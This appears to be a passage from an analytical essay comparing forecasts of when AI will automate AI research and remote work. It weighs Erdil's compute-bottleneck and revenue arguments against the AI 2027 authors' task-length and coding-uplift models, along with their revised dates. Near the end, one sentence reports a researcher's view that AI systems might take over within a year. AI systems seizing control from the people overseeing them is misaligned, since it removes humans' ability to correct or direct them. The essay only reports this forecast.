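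Erdil objected that one researcher's answer doesn't show what would happen to the whole industry. A researcher who loses most of their chips can still use what better-equipped colleagues discover. If every lab had a thirtieth of its compute, there would be far fewer discoveries to use. Nobody has run that experiment. Besiroglu said that some labs give different teams different amounts of compute but don't publish the results, and he doubted that the differences are extreme enough to reveal much.

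In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagined a company with the same total compute as a present-day lab, but far fewer researchers and far less time for them to think. Most people would expect this company to make much less progress than the lab. If so, Greenblatt and Lifland argued, a company with far more researchers and far more thinking time should make correspondingly more progress.

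The thought experiment is useful against anyone who claims that labour hardly matters. It is weaker against Erdil, because when bottlenecks are strong, cutting labour slows research more than adding labour speeds it up. In the formula with s = 0.7 and equal weights, cutting labour to a thirtieth reduces research to about a tenth of its usual pace, while multiplying labour by 30 raises it only about threefold. Today's methods also suit today's mix of people and chips, so a sudden change in either direction might do some harm at first.

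Patel asked both camps for a historical case in which one input rose sharply while the others stayed the same, and neither example he got is very close to an AI lab. Kokotajlo, improvising, suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machines and buildings multiplied much faster than people and growth still sped up. Erdil suggested an army with superb generals and only 100 soldiers.

### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

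Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s from what AI companies bought. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the price of labour relative to compute with the amount of compute each company used per employee. If companies switch heavily to compute when it gets cheaper, the two inputs are good substitutes. Their first estimate of s was 2.58, far above 1, which would mean that limited computing power puts no ceiling on the acceleration.

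Their second estimate, from the same data, was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the first counts raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages, while the second counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages did. Companies paid for these experiments anyway, which suggests they had no good alternative.

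The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Getting the fraction wrong wouldn't matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate in particular could be badly off. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

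So this study can't settle the argument, and theory hasn't settled it yet either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of software-driven takeoff but leaves bottlenecks caused by limited experimental compute for future research.

The camps are closer on whether the loop would work if compute didn't matter. Forethought concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would be enough for progress to keep accelerating. Drawing on Epoch's earlier estimates, Erdil and Barnett thought a singularity was about as likely as not if compute didn't matter. Most of the gap between the 10% estimate and a confident forecast of takeoff comes from concerns about compute and doubts about automating researchers.

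By 2026 there was some evidence from inside the labs. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic warned that the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that the poll estimate is probably somewhat high. In the model's April system card, it wrote that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress.

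If compute matters, one would expect a gap like the one between a fourfold gain for individuals and less than a doubling for the company. The gap is almost no help in estimating the ceiling, though, because four times the labour gives between 1.8 and 2 times the research at all three elasticities in the table above. The estimates for the three elasticities differ much only when labour grows far more than that.

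Ordinary software shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Releasing an app rarely requires a large cluster of chips, so the gap is better evidence for Newman's point about uneven speed-ups than for Erdil's point about compute.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Anthropic poll to check whether AI progress had already begun to sustain itself, meaning that AI could keep speeding up its own development with no extra people or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that 15% more research effort makes software about 15% more efficient, which raises the next model's score by about one point. Progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

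Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over that time, each point added about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. On this rough calculation, the loop wasn't yet strong enough. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

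They also mention OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably thinks the AI's work is worth the compute, but running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

A lab could learn much more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but admit it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI agents as the extra researchers, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

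## When AI will do all remote work

The two camps' dates usually refer to different events, which makes them look further apart than they are. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, while Erdil's 2045 date is for AI that can do "literally everything" a remote worker does. Someone could believe both dates if they thought automating the rest of remote work would take another 18 years.

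The scenario's year was also somewhat earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that when the team began drafting in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AI that could automate basically all human work. His median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years.

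Erdil has also given several dates. On Epoch AI's podcast, he and Barnett discussed when AI could do any job that can in principle be done remotely, and Erdil said "maybe 30 years". His estimate of 35 years on the same podcast was for economic growth. About three weeks later, Patel released the interview in which Erdil said 2045, which was 20 years away at the time, although Patel titled that part "AGI will take another 3 decades". The ten-year gap between Erdil's two answers suggests that his median is rough.

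The fairest comparison with Erdil's date is the AI 2027 authors' date for what they now call top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is slightly more demanding than Erdil's.

### Erdil's revenue extrapolation

Erdil complained in his essay that people with short timelines rarely say which trend they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and extrapolating the share of US income that goes to workers would put the automation of all remote work a century or more away. He instead extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to nearly everyone building AI.

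Erdil then estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, its annual revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought the truth was in between. He assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled, which gave him an estimate of roughly twenty years.

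He wrote that any slowdown at all would lead to multi-decade timelines. That isn't right. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years until the seventh doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years. With a 30% fall, the total is 26 years, or about 20 if the first doubling takes nine months.

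Erdil's main reason for expecting a large slowdown is the internet boom. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. One industry is weak evidence, but it shows that such growth can end suddenly.

The $20 trillion threshold matters just as much. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people charge, companies might spend only $2 trillion on it. On the middle path in the table, revenue would reach $2 trillion in about six years, because the last few doublings take most of the time. Erdil answers that the first AI able to do all this work won't be cheap. He noted that the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly the world's GDP per person, and that this figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had greatly improved.

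Erdil also checked his date against the computing power of human brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 calculations in twenty years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then pay for about 10^26 calculations a second. He estimated that one brain does 10^15 a second, so eight billion brains do about 10^25, and the chips would have ten times as much computing power as all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together matched only about four million brains.

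This check suggests that twenty years is enough time for AI to take over all remote work, but it doesn't show that it will take that long. A tenth of the spending would buy enough computing power to match every human brain on Earth, and remote work should require less than that because most people don't have jobs that can be done remotely.

Besiroglu reached a similar date by counting abilities. He told Patel that AI had gained one big new ability about every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning. Each had taken about a thousandfold increase in training compute. Doing all remote work might require several more, such as staying coherent over very long projects. But he thought companies could increase compute only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before they were spending a sizable share of world output on it. The argument's weak point is that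 nobody knows how many big abilities are left or whether each needs a thousand times more compute.

### How the AI 2027 authors got their dates

AI 2027 started from a measure developed by METR, which gives AI systems software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each one, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In early 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months. AI 2027 extended the trend to the task length a superhuman coder would have to handle, then added time for the gap between tidy test tasks and real engineering.

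If an AI can do tasks that take a person four hours, and a superhuman coder has to do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, then the length of tasks AI can do must double nine times. That would take a little over five years at seven months per doubling, or three years at four months per doubling.

AI 2027 also suggests that the doublings in task length might get faster. One reasonable argument for this is that an engineer who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one without learning much more. But this assumption can affect the forecast more than everything else in it. If the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. An AI that could do only one-second tasks today would reach unlimited length on the same day as one that could do four-hour tasks. Critics thought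 there was too little evidence for an assumption with such a large effect.

Lifland partly agreed that the model shouldn't be taken at face value. It predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He later wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. The team's replacement model, released in December 2025, moved full automation of coding three to five years later but was still very sensitive to the same assumption. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that assumption alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

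In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that the task-length method had "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace every engineer, or whether any finite length is enough. The team therefore added two other methods. It prefers the one based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that AI could replace all the engineers at an uplift of about 20. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. AI would then automate coding in about May 2028, though his full model gives an earlier date because the doublings speed up. If today's uplift is 1.04, which he considers about the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If it is 4, as Anthropic's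 staff reported on average, the date is September 2027. The forecast is therefore much less sensitive to errors about today's uplift than to errors about the shape of METR's curve.

The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, much as Erdil extrapolated NVIDIA's. The results differ because the AI Futures Project assumes revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year and AI could replace programmers long before it could do all office work. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But he chose the inputs to all of them, and the team acknowledged that it might have favoured numbers that confirmed its views.

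### Which predictions have held up

Erdil's record is easiest to check on revenue, which he called the most informative evidence for him. In 2023 he expected the leading labs to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year after about ten years. OpenAI reached that range in three. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, though it had barely grown in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

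This doesn't yet count against his middle path. If revenue doubles in the first year, after twenty months it will be 3.2 times its starting level with steady growth and 2.8 times on the middle path. Ordinary fluctuations in a company's revenue could easily hide a difference that small, and the paths only separate clearly later.

Besiroglu had told Patel that OpenAI earning $500 billion, ten times what it earns now, would change his mind considerably. He gave it about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion, but said that earning that much wouldn't change his mind much.

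His other test was for an AI to download an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam, with no guides to learn from, and play it to the end. In April 2025 Erdil thought AI was very far from playing such a game. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by 2027. He also expects it to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His current timeline must already account for most of this, so he would have little reason to shorten it again if these predictions come true.

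AI has also produced the kind of new mathematical idea that Erdil had never seen from a reasoning model. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Erdil had already admitted in March 2025 that he'd been too pessimistic about mathematics, but he thought this barely affected his timelines because so little of the economy consists of proving theorems.

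The AI 2027 authors have graded their own predictions. They put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in April 2026 and at 70–90% in August. They thought the early-2026 chapter, about automating coding, was very accurate. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about seven months, close to the six AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes an all-out push for chips by mid-2026, but it hadn't done either. The leading labs were also less secure against hackers than AI 2027 predicted, and a survey the authors used to track public interest in AI showed no increase.

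These grades depend on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. They are also little evidence about the later part of the scenario. Erdil could agree with most of the story up to 2026 and still expect a shortage of chips or practical experience to hold back progress in 2027.

### How the dates have moved

After publishing *AI 2027*, its authors moved their dates later and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains the first shift back to earlier dates. The length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR, had been growing faster than expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, he also lowered the task length an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that second change moves the date about six months earlier.

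| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, all coding | Lifland, all coding | Erdil, all remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | – | – | about 2063 |
| Spring 2025 | – | 2030 | about 2055, then 2045 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| November 2026 | by end of 2027 | by end of 2027 | 2040 |

The November figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher, which they think will probably arrive in 2027. An AI that can do all of AI research can also do the coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

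The main cause of this change was a new report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's model, this had less than a 4% chance.

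They then extrapolated from the new estimate in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

This conclusion relies heavily on one estimate. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which is much less remarkable. Because the measurement is so uncertain and contradicts the model so strongly, some of the error is probably in the measurement.

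Even so, it counts against Erdil's original account, in which broad automation comes before the acceleration. If METR is roughly right, progress at one leading lab has already sped up substantially.

The report also changed other people's minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. He also wrote that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within a year. Mowshowitz found many sceptics too.

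Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast later that month. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's earlier 10% covered ten years, so he now thinks it several times more likely in any given year. Patel was surprised by how much they agreed. But Erdil still thinks the evidence for the feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence, and his median for full automation is 2040.

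Every revision in Erdil's column of the table moves his date earlier. In March 2025, Barnett asked him whether, if new evidence kept shortening his timelines, he should perhaps "update all the way" immediately. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to be sure there was a bias, and that he didn't find Kokotajlo's dates believable. He has since moved his median earlier again, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss.
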